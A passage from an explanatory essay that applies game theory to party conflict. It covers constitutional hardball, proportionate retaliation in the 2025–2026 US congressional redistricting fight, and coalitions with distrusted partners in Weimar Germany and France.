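Schultz's argument concerns states, but a party whose primary voters suspect its leaders of weakness faces a similar political problem. If party A wants party B to make the first move, A may do better to approach a respected B legislator with a record of fighting A than one who has always been friendly. A's praise for a moderate in B can even do harm by confirming her primary voters' suspicions.

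### A public that punishes those who object

Voters may judge whoever complains about a defection, as well as the parties that defect or cooperate. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models a population with three kinds of behaviour. Defenders stand up for democratic institutions, disruptors break the norms of those institutions, and the non-punishing public does not punish disruptors but penalises the defenders who confront them. Members of this public need not oppose democracy. They may be tired of conflict, loyal to a party or indifferent.

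The three behaviours compete according to the replicator equation. Topaz deliberately favours the defenders by assuming that they beat disruptors whenever only those two are present. The third group changes the outcome, because a rare behaviour can grow or shrink depending on what everyone else is doing:

| Nearly everyone is | A few defenders | A few non-punishers | A few disruptors |
|---|---|---|---|
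| A defender | – | Spread | Die out |
| A non-punisher | Die out | – | Spread |
| A disruptor | Spread | Die out or spread | – |

The bottom row separates the model's two regimes. In the exploitation regime, a few non-punishers among disruptors die out, and the three behaviours beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Defenders drive back the disruptors. Once disruption is rare, defenders still bear the burden of vigilance, and non-punishers, who avoid that burden and dislike confrontation, replace them. With the defenders gone, disruptors face no punishment and return.

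Whether this cycle persists depends on six rates, one for each entry in the table. If the product of the three rates of decline exceeds the product of the three rates of growth, the population swings ever closer to having only one kind of behaviour at a time. For example, if every rate of decline is 1.5 and every rate of growth is 1, each period of disruption eventually lasts 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as long as the one before. If every rate of decline is instead 1 and every rate of growth is 1.5, the swings die down and each behaviour settles at a third of the population.

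In the accommodation regime, non-punishers can spread among disruptors, so the two can live together without defenders. Let g be the rate at which a few defenders grow among disruptors, and h the rate at which a few non-punishers do. Among non-punishers, let s be the rate at which a few defenders decline and r the rate at which a few disruptors grow. Defenders disappear entirely if

h ≥ g / (1 + s/r).

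If g, s and r are all 1, the limit is 0.5. With h at 0.6, defenders die out and disruptors make up 62.5 percent of the population, even though defenders do better against disruptors than non-punishers do. With h at 0.2 and the remaining two rates also at 1, all three survive, but defenders are only 11 percent of the population and disruptors 56 percent. Defenders can therefore die out or stay rare even if they win every direct contest with disruptors, because the audience penalizes them for fighting.

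Small populations behave differently because a behaviour can vanish when the last person gives it up. In Topaz's simulations of the exploitation regime with 1,000 people who only imitated each other, the non-punishing public usually disappeared first, and defenders took over in 73 percent of runs. When people occasionally adopted a behaviour at random, disruptors kept reappearing, and in populations of 1,000 or more they held a majority between 19 and 45 percent of the time. Newcomers keep entering real politics, so the simulations with random adoption are probably the better guide.

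Nobody has directly tested the model's assumption that the people who spare norm-breakers are largely the same people who penalise those who confront them. Topaz cites separate evidence for each tendency. The small penalties that Graham and Svolik found support the first. For the second, he cites findings that uncivil televised debates lower political trust, and that violence by protesters in the United States in the 1960s produced a backlash at the polls while non-violent protest did not. *Do citizens care more about deliberative values than electoral democracy?* (2026), a survey experiment with 5,303 people in four countries, reports that citizens disapprove more of breaches of the norms of political debate than of attacks on free and fair elections. None of this establishes that voters punish peaceful criticism, legislative oversight or lawsuits. In the experiment by Myers and colleagues,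 a governor who merely spoke out against a critic faced no penalty.

Both regimes also require defenders to do worse than non-punishers even when there is no disruptor to confront. That disadvantage could come from the burden of constant vigilance, but not from a penalty that applies only during a confrontation. The model treats officials and voters as one population and keeps the payoffs fixed as institutions weaken. Topaz notes that surveys alone can't show which regime a country is in, because that depends on how fast each behaviour spreads where another dominates.

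Lupu and colleagues' finding that people became more tolerant of a party that struck back need not contradict the second tendency. Those people were judging whether a breach was justified, whereas Topaz's public penalises people for objecting to one. In Topaz's terms, a party that answers a partisan map with its own is a disruptor. If both findings hold, voters make it easier for A to copy B's breach than to campaign against it, even if A would rather have restored the old rules.

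## Retaliation in kind: constitutional hardball and the fight over US congressional maps

Under conditional reciprocity, party A penalizes party B for breaking a truce. The simplest penalty is usually to copy B's move, which can restore the truce or start a feud. The two main American parties tried this on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, when ten states adopted new congressional maps mid-decade. That was the most since the 1800s, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Who Really Won The Midterms’ Gerrymandering War?*

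### Hardball and forbearance

The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet coined the term "constitutional hardball". *Constitutional Hardball* (Tushnet, 2004) describes conduct that standard legal doctrine can defend, though sometimes only barely, but that conflicts with settled understandings of how politicians should behave, in disputes where control of the whole national government is at stake. He thinks politicians turn to hardball when they see a chance to transform the constitutional order permanently. That would make it difficult to deter, because a party that expects to win permanently sees no later round in which its rival could retaliate, so it behaves as if its discount factor δ were close to zero.

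Forbearance is the opposite of constitutional hardball. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt popularised the term in *How Democracies Die* (2018), pairing it with mutual toleration, the acceptance of rivals as legitimate. Shortform's *The Partisan Advantage and Constitutional Hardball* summarises their argument that a party that breaks unwritten norms for a short-term advantage is likely to provoke retaliation, and that the exchange weakens both forbearance and toleration.

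Redrawing congressional maps between censuses is a standard example of hardball. No federal law forbids it, but states ordinarily redraw their maps only once a decade, after the census. In *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, Pozen (2019) cites earlier examples from the mid-2000s, when Republican legislators passed such plans in Colorado, Georgia and Texas. He contrasts these tactics with "anti-hardball", which removes the opportunity for them, here by giving the power to draw districts to a politically neutral body, as most of the world does.

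### How long and how large a penalty should be

Grim trigger leaves no way back from a mistake. Suppose A and B instead agree that after a breach both defect for n rounds and then return to the truce. A party gains T − R by cheating and loses R − P in each round of punishment, so the penalty deters if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

With the standard payoffs, both differences are 2, and the sum of the powers of δ must be at least 1.

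| Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ at which the penalty deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.51 |
| For ever | 0.50 |

Win-stay, lose-shift fails to deter cheating because it retaliates for only one round. Three rounds of retaliation deter almost as well as permanent retaliation. If the breach was a mistake, each party loses 6 points and the truce resumes, whereas permanent retaliation would end it. But both parties have to know when the penalty ends. If A returns to cooperation in the fourth round and B still expects retaliation, B defects again and the penalty starts over.

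The penalty also has to depend on what B did. Let r be the chance that A redraws its maps if B does, and e the chance that A redraws even if B holds back. Suppose B's new maps would gain it g seats, A's would cost B L seats, and both would apply at the same election. B then gains nothing by redrawing if

(r − e)L ≥ g.

Seat-for-seat retaliation, with L equal to g, meets this condition only if A is certain to respond to a breach and to hold back otherwise. If B thinks A is 40 percent likely to redraw anyway, A would need to threaten to take more than eight seats to deter B from taking five. B's distrust therefore pushes A toward disproportionate threats, which B can easily see as aggression.

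How far can A go without starting a new round of escalation? In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling studied tacit bargaining, in which enemies who can't negotiate openly still settle on limits. The limits that hold tend to be simple and easy for both sides to recognise without discussion, such as a river or the complete avoidance of a weapon. "No gas" was a workable limit on the battlefields of the Second World War, whereas "some gas" would have left open how much, where and against whom. For electoral maps, "once a decade, after the census" is a similarly simple limit. "No more seats than the other side took" is much weaker, because the parties have to forecast how many seats each map will give them.

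### Countermeasures in international law

International lawyers have written down rules for retaliation between states that have no common enforcer. Pozen (2014), in *Self-Help and the Separation of Powers*, compares these rules with the way the US president and Congress respond to each other's misconduct. He calls these responses self-help, because the injured side acts by itself instead of waiting for a court. Self-help can deter wrongdoing quickly and with few resources. But the side that uses it judges its own case, and Pozen expects even people acting in good faith to make errors, since they tend to interpret the law in ways that suit them.

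A countermeasure is a non-violent act that would normally break an international obligation but is legal as a response to another state's breach. After France disrupted Pan American's service between London and Paris, the United States cancelled Air France's route from Paris to Los Angeles. Arbitrators approved the cancellation in 1978, although it would ordinarily have violated the two countries' aviation agreement.

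In 2001 the United Nations' International Law Commission set out conditions for such measures. The other state must actually have done wrong, and a state that misjudges this acts at its own risk. Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first give notice, demand that the wrong stop and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at compliance rather than punishment, and it must end once the other state complies. Each condition is also useful in the models. Notice gives the accused time to explain a misread move, and a response that ends on compliance shows the rival that its own conduct decides what happens next. Some lawyers would count a slightly stronger response as proportionate, because a wrongdoer may not take an exactly equal one seriously, and the inequality above gives a reason for that.

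Pozen argues that American politicians already follow a rough, unwritten version of these rules. If a president ignores senators' customary say over appointments, they may punish him by voting against his nominees, but they did not threaten to add seats to the Supreme Court in 2014 when they thought it had acted wrongly. Politicians who want to weaken the filibuster, which lets a Senate minority block a vote, describe their changes as "modest", while their opponents call the same changes a "nuclear option". Pozen grants that such statements may be self-serving. They are good evidence that politicians feel obliged to sound proportionate, but weaker evidence that they act proportionately.

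The comparison with electoral maps is also imperfect because constitutional hardball is lawful by definition. Retaliation in kind is therefore often closer to what international law calls retorsion, an unfriendly act that would be lawful even without provocation, such as limiting diplomatic relations, than to a countermeasure. In the mainstream view, only politics constrains retorsion, so if A wants its response to have an end and a limit, it has to set them itself.

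### Whether to answer hardball with hardball

Levitsky and Ziblatt's warning about escalation has many supporters. R Street's *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that if Democrats abandon norms because Donald Trump did, they risk a race to the bottom in which the whole country loses. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2020) agrees that answering broken norms with more rule-breaking usually speeds up the erosion of the system, but argues that on rare occasions it is the only way to save democracy.

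*Democracy-Reinforcing Hardball* (Bateman 2025) defines hardball by its aim of biasing outcomes toward one party through legal or constitutional changes. On that definition, some hardball could still strengthen democracy, and Bateman offers a framework for judging when it might succeed. He also argues that scholars who tell opponents of democratic decline never to use hardball make their own recommendations harder to carry out.

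Both sides of this dispute could be right. In the earlier example of unequal legal limits, B had too little legal power to deter A. If B changed the law to give itself equal power, it would be playing hardball, but it would also make a truce possible. If the two parties' powers were already equal, changing the law to gain more would only escalate the conflict. Retaliation is therefore easiest to defend when it removes an inequality that prevented deterrence and B would still prefer the new truce to continued fighting.

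In *Nate's 3 rules for constitutional hardball*, the statistician Nate Silver (2026) proposes a similar test for Democrats, asking that a reform be principled, create a stable equilibrium and be acceptable to voters. A one-party gerrymander (a map drawn for partisan advantage) fails the second rule unless it leads to an arrangement both parties will keep. A ban on gerrymandering could meet all three rules, even if one party had to force it through.

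### Whether hardball has been one-sided

American legal scholars also disagree about whether the two parties have used constitutional hardball equally. In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, Fishkin and Pozen argue that since at least the mid-1990s Republican officeholders have been more likely than Democrats to strain unwritten norms, although both have done it. They link this difference to Republicans having moved further from the political centre. The law professor David Bernstein replied that constitutional hardball was real but not noticeably asymmetric. Fishkin and Pozen answered him in *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (2019), repeating that the parties have often responded to each other, but that this doesn't mean they have done so equally.

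Pozen's 2014 article contains examples that support both positions. In 2011, House Republicans threatened to force the government to default on its debts unless President Obama accepted future deficit reductions. Obama used delays, waivers and creative readings of the law to rescue his health care reform, which Republicans in Congress would not help him repair. Scholars who only count aggressive acts may find the two sides about equal, but those who consider who acted first, or how much was at stake, may not.

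Counting also gives very different acts equal weight. Fishkin and Pozen welcome fellow law professor Jed Shugerman's distinction between hardball and "beanball", baseball's word for a pitch aimed at the batter's head. Shugerman uses the word for fundamentally antidemocratic tactics. Fishkin and Pozen argue that an aggressive move isn't necessarily wrongful, and that acts that strain the same norm can do very different amounts of damage.

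Which party has been more to blame in the past matters for party A's next move mainly because it affects whether a penalty can end a feud. Murase and Baek's strategy CAPRI restores cooperation by having the party at fault accept its punishment. If each side believes that the other has been worse for thirty years, neither will accept punishment.

### Texas and California

In the summer of 2025, Trump urged Republican states to redraw their congressional maps before the 2026 midterm elections because the party's majority in the House of Representatives was very narrow. Texas began in July, and in August Governor Greg Abbott signed a map meant to gain Republicans five seats.

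California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, had said before Texas acted that his state would respond. An independent commission had drawn California's map, so the legislature had to ask voters to set it aside. Under the first version of the proposal, the new map would take effect only if Texas or another state redrew its own. Legislators removed that condition once Texas had gone ahead. In November voters approved the measure, Proposition 50, with a map meant to gain Democrats five seats. The map lasts through the 2030 elections, after which the commission draws the districts again.

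California's answer is unusually close to a textbook penalty, though it misses some of the conditions for a countermeasure:

| Condition | California's map |
|---|---|
| A prior wrong | Texas broke a convention; federal courts don't police partisan maps |
| Notice | Newsom announced the response in advance |
| Proportion | Five seats for five |
| Reversibility | The commission regains its power after the 2030 census |
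| An end on compliance | None: the map stays even if Texas restores its old one |
| Aim only at those responsible | Republicans from California paid for a decision made in Austin and Washington |

California's threat to retaliate was less effective from the start because the Texas legislators who voted for the new map had no seats at risk in California. Only national leaders, who care about the party's total seats, had reason to weigh California's five seats against the five in Texas, and those leaders were the ones asking for the new map.

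Which party started the fight depends on how far back one looks. Oppenheim (2026), in *Who won the redistricting war?*, reports that Texas started it and California retaliated, and the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation agrees that Texas moved first. Republicans who defended the Texas map pointed to earlier maps, such as the lopsided one Democrats drew in Illinois after the 2020 census. Democrats can answer that Cook Political Report's *What is redistricting?* found that Republicans could gerrymander far more states than Democrats in that cycle, for a likely net gain of about three seats. But both parties drew those maps at the usual time. Texas was the first in this round to break the limit of one redraw per decade, although Republicans had also broken it in the mid-2000s.

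### The states that followed and the states that refused

Other states got new maps over the following months, as Lieb (2026) reports in *Republicans won the redistricting battle*. Missouri adopted a map in September 2025 that targeted one Democratic seat, and North Carolina did the same in October. A Republican-majority panel in Ohio approved districts that improved the party's chances in two seats. In November, a judge in Utah imposed a map that favoured Democrats in one seat.

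Cameron (2026) notes in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that Ohio's constitution required a new map and that Utah's new map followed a successful lawsuit against the old one, so these last two cases were not straightforward defections. A party official who counts only the seats that changed could mistake either for an attack, like the court-ordered map that started the feud in the earlier example of two tit-for-tat players.

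Several states refused to redraw their maps. Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois rejected requests from their own parties. In Maryland, a new map passed the Democratic lower house but died in the Democratic senate. In South Carolina and Indiana, new maps passed Republican lower houses but died in Republican senates.

Indiana was the most striking of these, because Trump had pressed its legislators hard. The state senate rejected the map in December 2025 by 31 to 19, with 21 of its 40 Republicans voting against it. *The Republicans' Biggest Backfire of the Midterms* (Cohen 2026), a Democratic commentator's account, says that Trump then backed challengers to legislators he considered disloyal. The Republican senators voted no despite the risk of losing their seats, which can make a leader break a truce. Indiana's Democrats were too weak to retaliate within the state, so fear of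 that can't explain the vote.

Restraint in one state did not bring restraint elsewhere. Jewish Insider's *Redistricting won't help Republicans as they once expected* (November 2025) had observed that Republican gains in Indiana and Democratic gains in Virginia would balance each other out. Indiana dropped its plan, but Virginia's Democrats, who had other provocations to answer, including Texas, went ahead with theirs. From an Indiana senator's point of view, though, holding back had achieved nothing. When a party retaliates against its rival as a whole, it gives the rival's moderates no reward for resisting their own leaders.

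### Virginia, Florida and the Supreme Court

On 21 April 2026, Virginia's voters narrowly approved a map that could have given Democrats up to four more seats. Retaliation briefly seemed to have worked. Axios' *Trump's redistricting war leaves Republicans worse off* (2026) applied the 2024 presidential results to the old and new districts in the seven states that had redrawn their maps. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, would have carried six more seats under the new maps.

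The lead lasted less than three weeks. Six days after Virginia's vote, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, unveiled a map with four more Republican seats. Axios' *2026 map swings back toward Trump* (2026) describes it as a response to Virginia. Two days later, the US Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais*. It held that Louisiana's map, which had two majority-Black districts, was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, and weakened Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which had protected minority voters' representation. Louisiana, Tennessee and Alabama then each moved to use a map that threatened one Democratic seat. On 8 May, Virginia's supreme court struck down the map its voters had just approved.

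Here is how estimates of the overall effect changed:

| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republicans gain 0 or 1 seat overall |
| Late April 2026, before Florida and *Callais* | Harris carries six more seats than on the old maps |
| Early June 2026 | Republicans gain about ten seats overall, from 16 targets against the Democrats' six |

Under a rule of proportionate retaliation, the right response for each party would have been different at each of these dates. Virginia's four seats could look like a fair response to the Republican maps of 2025, and Florida's four like a fair response to Virginia's. Florida's map is also weak evidence that Virginia provoked the escalation, because Republicans had been considering a new map in Florida since at least November 2025. DeSantis may have retaliated, or he may have found a good moment to do what he already wanted.

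The sequence fits the argument about unequal legal limits better than it fits simple retaliation. Courts gave Republican states more freedom to redraw their maps but stopped Democrats in Virginia from redrawing theirs, even after they won a statewide vote to do so. The US Supreme Court also set aside an order that could have gained Democrats a seat in New York. California showed that a party can loosen limits it has imposed on itself, but that also required a statewide vote.

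### The results in November 2026

Democrats then won the House in a landslide. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, counted at least 257 Democratic seats out of 435, the party's most since 2008. Missouri's new map was by then no longer part of the fight, which left 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn to win. The next table combines early results from Oppenheim with later ones from Stanton (2026), in *Four States May Redraw Their Congressional Maps After Midterm Blue Tsunami*, and from the elections analyst Sean Trende.

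| State | Seats targeted | Targeted seats won | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 1 | Republicans lost two seats of their own |
| Florida | 4 | 0, with a Democrat narrowly ahead in one | |
| Ohio | 2 | 0 | |
| North Carolina | 1 | 0 | Republicans lost six or seven seats of their own |
| Alabama | 1 | 0 | |
| Tennessee | 1 | 1 | A Republican trailed in another seat |
| Louisiana | 1 | Runoff due, Republicans favoured | |
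| **Republican total** | **15** | **2, with 2 undecided** | |
| California | 5 | 5 | |
| Utah | 1 | 1 | |
| **Democratic total** | **6** | **6** | |

(The undecided races are as they stood on 9 November.)

Many Democrats concluded that the Republican maps were "dummymanders", gerrymanders that hurt the party that drew them. Gerrymanders can backfire this way because a party can win more districts only by spreading its voters more thinly. Suppose a party has 54 percent of the vote in a state with ten equally sized districts. Under a cautious map, it wins seven districts with 60 percent of the vote and loses three with 40 percent, while under an aggressive map it wins nine with only 57 percent and loses one with 27 percent.

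| Swing against the party, in points of the vote | Seats on the cautious map | Seats on the aggressive map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary year, the party does better with the aggressive map than with the alternative. In a bad year it does far worse, and in a very bad year the choice makes no difference.

Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, argues that Republicans lost seats in 2026 mostly because it was a very bad year for them. He worked out how far the typical district in each state had moved from its 2024 presidential result and applied that swing to the old maps. In North Carolina, the margin moved about 17.4 points toward Democrats, enough to give them ten of the 14 seats on the old map too, which was already aggressive. In Texas, redistricting had not weakened the two Republican seats that fell,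 and the new lines won the party one seat it would otherwise have lost. In Florida, the new lines may have saved two Republican seats.

The method is rough, as Trende acknowledges. New districts can change who runs, how many people vote and how well voters know their representative, and he was writing before officials had counted all the ballots. But other analysts came to similar conclusions. Rakich found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026) found that redistricting seemed to backfire in only one state, North Carolina, and only barely.

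The opposite view rests mostly on counting seats. News From The States' *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026) cites the Democrats' redistricting committee, which wrote in a memo that Republicans made no net gains in the states where they targeted Democratic seats. The maps may still have helped Republicans, who might have lost more seats without them. Cohen goes further and claims that Democrats would have won all nine seats in Indiana, instead of three, if Republicans had redrawn the map there. He offers no calculation, and Republicans would have had to draw an extraordinarily reckless map to produce that result.

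### Whether the threat of retaliation deterred anyone

California's warning did not stop Texas. Either Republican leaders doubted that Californians would set aside their own commission, or they expected to come out ahead even if they did. By June 2026 the second belief looked correct. Republicans had targeted 16 seats and Democrats six, so Republicans expected to gain about ten if both parties redrew, compared with none under a truce. Counted in seats, P was greater than R for Republicans, so they were in deadlock, and no legal response by Democrats would have deterred them. In April, when Democrats seemed to be ahead, the same leaders might have preferred a truce. Court rulings did much to change the game within a few weeks, so nobody could have designed a reliable penalty in advance.

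California's response also didn't stop other states from redrawing their maps. North Carolina did so in October 2025, when Californians were about to vote on theirs. Retaliation might have discouraged some of the Republican states that refused to redraw, but the reporting on those refusals doesn't show that it did. Democratic Maryland and Illinois also refused, without facing any comparable threat.

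The penalty may have had little effect. Republicans held nine of California's seats and lost the five that Proposition 50 targeted. By Trende's estimate, the swing alone would have left them with five seats or even four on the commission's old map, so they lost at most about one seat because of the retaliation. The new map packed so many Republican voters into Jay Obernolte's district that it may have saved his seat. In Utah, Republicans lost one seat under the judge's map but might have lost three under the old one.

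The attempt to protect a majority from a hostile electorate therefore failed. *Trump's Redistricting Plan Was Supposed To Protect The House* (International Business Times, 2026) gives several reasons, including the plan's reliance on the coalition that elected Trump in 2024, a shift among Latino voters and court battles. It also lists Democratic counter-maps, but they can't explain why Republicans lost redrawn districts in Texas or Ohio.

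Even a successful redraw had a limited chance of deciding who controlled the House. According to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026), Democrats needed to run 3.1 points ahead of Harris's 2024 margins to win a majority under the old maps, and 4.9 points ahead under the new ones. The new maps could therefore decide control only if the Democrats' improvement fell between those two figures. In June, polls suggested an improvement of about 7.5 points. If the polls' error had a standard deviation of 4 points, the chance of an improvement in that range was about 12 percent.

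Republican leaders may now be less willing to redraw maps, but for a reason that has little to do with Democratic deterrence. In *What Democrats' Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle* (Lee 2026), the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos says they may hesitate because their maps failed to hold back the Democratic wave. If so, they expect to gain less from redrawing but have learned little about how much a fight would hurt them. Trende expects the Republican maps to perform better in 2028 or 2030 if either is a poor year for Democrats. Republicans would then be tempted to redraw again, and Democrats would have to deter them with a threat that had never been tested in an ordinary year.

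### The position in December 2026

Both parties have slowed their redistricting without agreeing to stop. National Journal's *A détente in the redistricting wars?* (2026) reports that Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, dismissed the idea of reviving his state's map. Political Wire's *Redistricting War Cools After Midterms* (2026) carries an extract from Punchbowl News, which found that most of the Democrats it interviewed said they would stop if Republicans did. This is conditional reciprocity, but the party has no formal strategy behind it.

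ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026) reports that Democrats disagree about whether to draw new maps. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker of the House, wants legislation within a year to ban both partisan gerrymandering and mid-decade redraws, but says that Democrats are "not going to unilaterally disarm" if Republicans continue. Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey is not interested in a new map, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania says it is not on the agenda "at this time". According to Punchbowl, Democratic governors who may run for president also don't want to look too partisan, a motive that has nothing to do with Republicans.

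Other Democrats are keeping open the option of redrawing their maps. Maryland's voters approved an amendment that makes a new map easier to defend in court, and Governor Wes Moore opposes giving up the option unilaterally. In Wisconsin, governor-elect David Crowley has said he would sign a new map, and the incoming legislative leaders are seriously considering one. New York's legislature has taken the first step toward allowing mid-decade redraws. Mississippi's Republican governor, Tate Reeves, said in May that he expected new lines before the 2027 elections, though Stanton doubts that his party still wants them.

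These options could make the offer of a truce more believable by showing what Democrats would do if Republicans refused it. But they could also undermine the offer. If Wisconsin redraws its map in 2027 while Republican states hold back, Republicans will conclude that restraint gains them nothing, as Indiana's senators had reason to conclude when Virginia went ahead.

Wisconsin also shows why the parties may disagree about what a truce would preserve. Trump carried six of its eight districts in 2024 while winning the state by less than a percentage point, so Wisconsin's Democrats can present a new map as a correction. The *New York Times* analysis estimated that party-blind maps would have given Democrats nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. A ban on mid-decade redraws would set the kind of simple limit that Schelling's argument supports, but if it took effect now, it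 would freeze the current maps until after the 2030 census. A ban on partisan maps would remove more of the inequality, but somebody would have to decide which maps are partisan.

Democrats can't enact a ban by themselves either. Their 257 House seats are well short of the 290 needed to override a veto there, so they need Trump's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes. Republican members have some reason to consider a ban. After losing so many seats, they can no longer be sure of controlling more of the map-drawing than Democrats, so they may no longer be in deadlock, where a party prefers continued retaliation to mutual restraint.

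## Common fronts and coalition governments with a distrusted partner

A party that doesn't trust its rival may still join forces with it against a third party that both fear more. Suppose party C has a 60 percent chance of winning the next election, and its victory would cost party A 10 points. A front with party B would cut C's chance to 30 percent, but A would have to make concessions worth 2 points, such as giving up some seats or policies. The front is therefore worth

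(0.6 − 0.3) × 10 − 2 = 1

to A. Now suppose that B may break its word after the victory, for instance by passing laws it had promised to drop, and that this would cost A 4 points. If b is the chance that this happens, the front is worth 1 − 4b, and A should join only if b is below 25 percent.

B can only break its word if the front wins, which happens 70 percent of the time. A can therefore join as long as it thinks a victorious B would be less than about 36 percent likely to cheat. Like the threshold belief in repeated games, this limit depends on the stakes as much as on B's character:

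| Cost to A if C wins | Value of the front if B keeps its word | Highest acceptable chance that a victorious B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.5 | None |
| 8 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 1 | 36% |
| 15 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 16 or more | 2.8 or more | 100% |

If A would lose 16 points or more from C's victory, A should join even if B is certain to cheat. If A would lose only 5, it should stay out even if B is completely honest. B therefore has an interest in making C look as dangerous as possible.

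Fear of C can also change the kind of game that A and B are playing. Suppose each party's concessions, made separately, cost it 2 points and cut C's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A's payoffs are then:

| | C's victory costs 10 | C's victory costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Only B concedes | −4.5 | −6.75 |
| Both concede | −5 | −6.5 |
| Neither concedes | −6 | −9 |
| Only A concedes | −6.5 | −8.75 |

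At a cost of 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15, A does better by conceding regardless of what B does, so A needs no promise from B. If concessions work only when both parties make them, the game is closer to a stag hunt.

The fear that brings a party and a distrusted partner together may disappear when they defeat their common opponent. If that opponent then falls apart, the partner no longer needs the party and has less reason to keep its promises. A front is safer if the opponent is likely to be a serious threat again at the next election.

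### Making promises hold

Parties that govern together often publish a written agreement. Courts won't enforce it, but it lets voters, party members and other possible partners see what would count as a breach. It fails when something happens that the parties did not foresee. Germany's three-party coalition of 2021 had planned to spend €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing on climate and industry. The Constitutional Court blocked this in November 2023, and a year later the coalition broke up over the budget. An agreement also does little to restrain a party whose supporters want it to break the deal.

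Partners can instead deliver their promises in stages. If A splits its possible loss of 4 points into four steps of 1 point, and takes each step only after B has completed its previous one, A loses at most 1 point before it can stop. In the example, the front would then be worth joining however likely B was to cheat. But one partner has to go first, and some promises can't be split, such as a vote to make B's leader prime minister. As with any series of small tests, B may also cheat on the last and largest step.

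A party that controls a ministry can carry out part of the coalition deal without relying on its partner. This safeguard fails if the partner controls the money or holds a ministry that gives it power over the party. When German conservatives helped make Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933, they thought they had contained him by giving the Nazis only three of the eleven cabinet posts. But one of the three Nazis, Hermann Göring, also took charge of Prussia's interior ministry, and with it the police in a state with about three fifths of Germany's population.

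Mutual vetoes let each partner block what it fears most, but they can't force a partner to keep its promises. Vetoes also give the most leverage to whichever party is happier with the status quo, and a party can use its veto to demand something unrelated.

The least demanding arrangement covers only one issue or one election. Neither side promises anything afterwards, so the distrusted partner has little to betray. But the parties have to bargain again each time, and an electoral pact does not settle who will govern if it succeeds.

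### Weimar Germany

In the German election of November 1932, the Social Democrats and the Communists together won 37 percent of the vote and 221 seats, while the Nazis won 33 percent and 196 seats. The Nazis were openly hostile to both parties, but the two parties did not unite against them.

The German Communists called the Social Democrats "social fascists". From the late 1920s, the Communist International, which coordinated communist parties from Moscow, held that capitalism was entering its final crisis and that social democracy was keeping workers from revolution. The German Communists also had their own grievances. In January 1919, a Social Democratic-led government used right-wing volunteer troops against a revolt in Berlin, and these troops murdered the Communist leaders Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht. In May 1929, Berlin's police, under a Social Democratic chief, killed about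 thirty people when Communists defied a ban on demonstrations. In 1931, the Communists backed a referendum, started by the nationalist right and supported by the Nazis, to bring down Prussia's Social Democratic-led government.

Distrust was only part of the reason. Many Communists also expected a Nazi government to be brief and to hasten the revolution. This expectation puts them near the top row of the first table, where C's victory does so little harm that a front isn't worth joining even with an honest partner.

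The Social Democrats had good reason to distrust the Communists too. The Social Democrats had helped found the parliamentary republic, which the Communists wanted to replace with a Soviet-style state. The Communists usually offered a "united front from below", which invited Social Democratic workers to follow Communist leaders instead of their own. Social Democratic leaders saw this as an attempt to take over their party. They also feared that an alliance with the Communists would frighten off the Catholic Centre Party, their partner in Prussia, and drive middle-class voters to the Nazis.

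The German Social Democrats formed a common front with conservatives they distrusted. From 1930 they tolerated Heinrich Brüning's conservative government to keep the Nazis out, and in 1932 they supported the monarchist Paul von Hindenburg for president against Hitler. The Communists treated this support for Hindenburg as proof that the Social Democrats were on the side of reaction. Hindenburg won by 53 percent to 37, but within ten months he had made Hitler chancellor. The Communists called for a general strike when the national government deposed Prussia's government in July 1932, and again when Hitler took office. The Social Democratic leaders refused both times, with millions of workers unemployed.

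It is uncertain how much a left-wing front would have reduced the Nazis' chances. The two parties together had only 37 percent of the vote, so they couldn't form a majority, and the president appointed the chancellor. An alliance that included Communists might also have pushed conservatives and the army toward Hitler sooner. The case is therefore better evidence of how rivals can misjudge a common threat than of what they could have achieved together.

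The Communists changed course after the Nazis had crushed both the Communist and Social Democratic parties in Germany. French Communists and Socialists signed a pact in July 1934, and in 1935 the Communist International told its members to form popular fronts with socialists and liberals against fascism. Popular fronts won elections in Spain and France in 1936, and the French Communists supported the Socialist prime minister Léon Blum without taking any ministries. They could cooperate without liking the Socialists any better because they now thought a fascist victory would do far more harm, and the Soviet Union wanted allies against Germany. When the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939, the Communist International abandoned the policy. A partner that takes orders from elsewhere can change sides for reasons unrelated to the other partners' behavior.

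### France in 2024

French voters had used a "republican front" several times before 2024. According to ABC News' *The far right seemed to have a lock on France's legislative elections*, left-wing voters helped the conservative Jacques Chirac defeat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen in a presidential runoff, and the same tactic helped Emmanuel Macron beat Le Pen's daughter Marine in 2017 and 2022.

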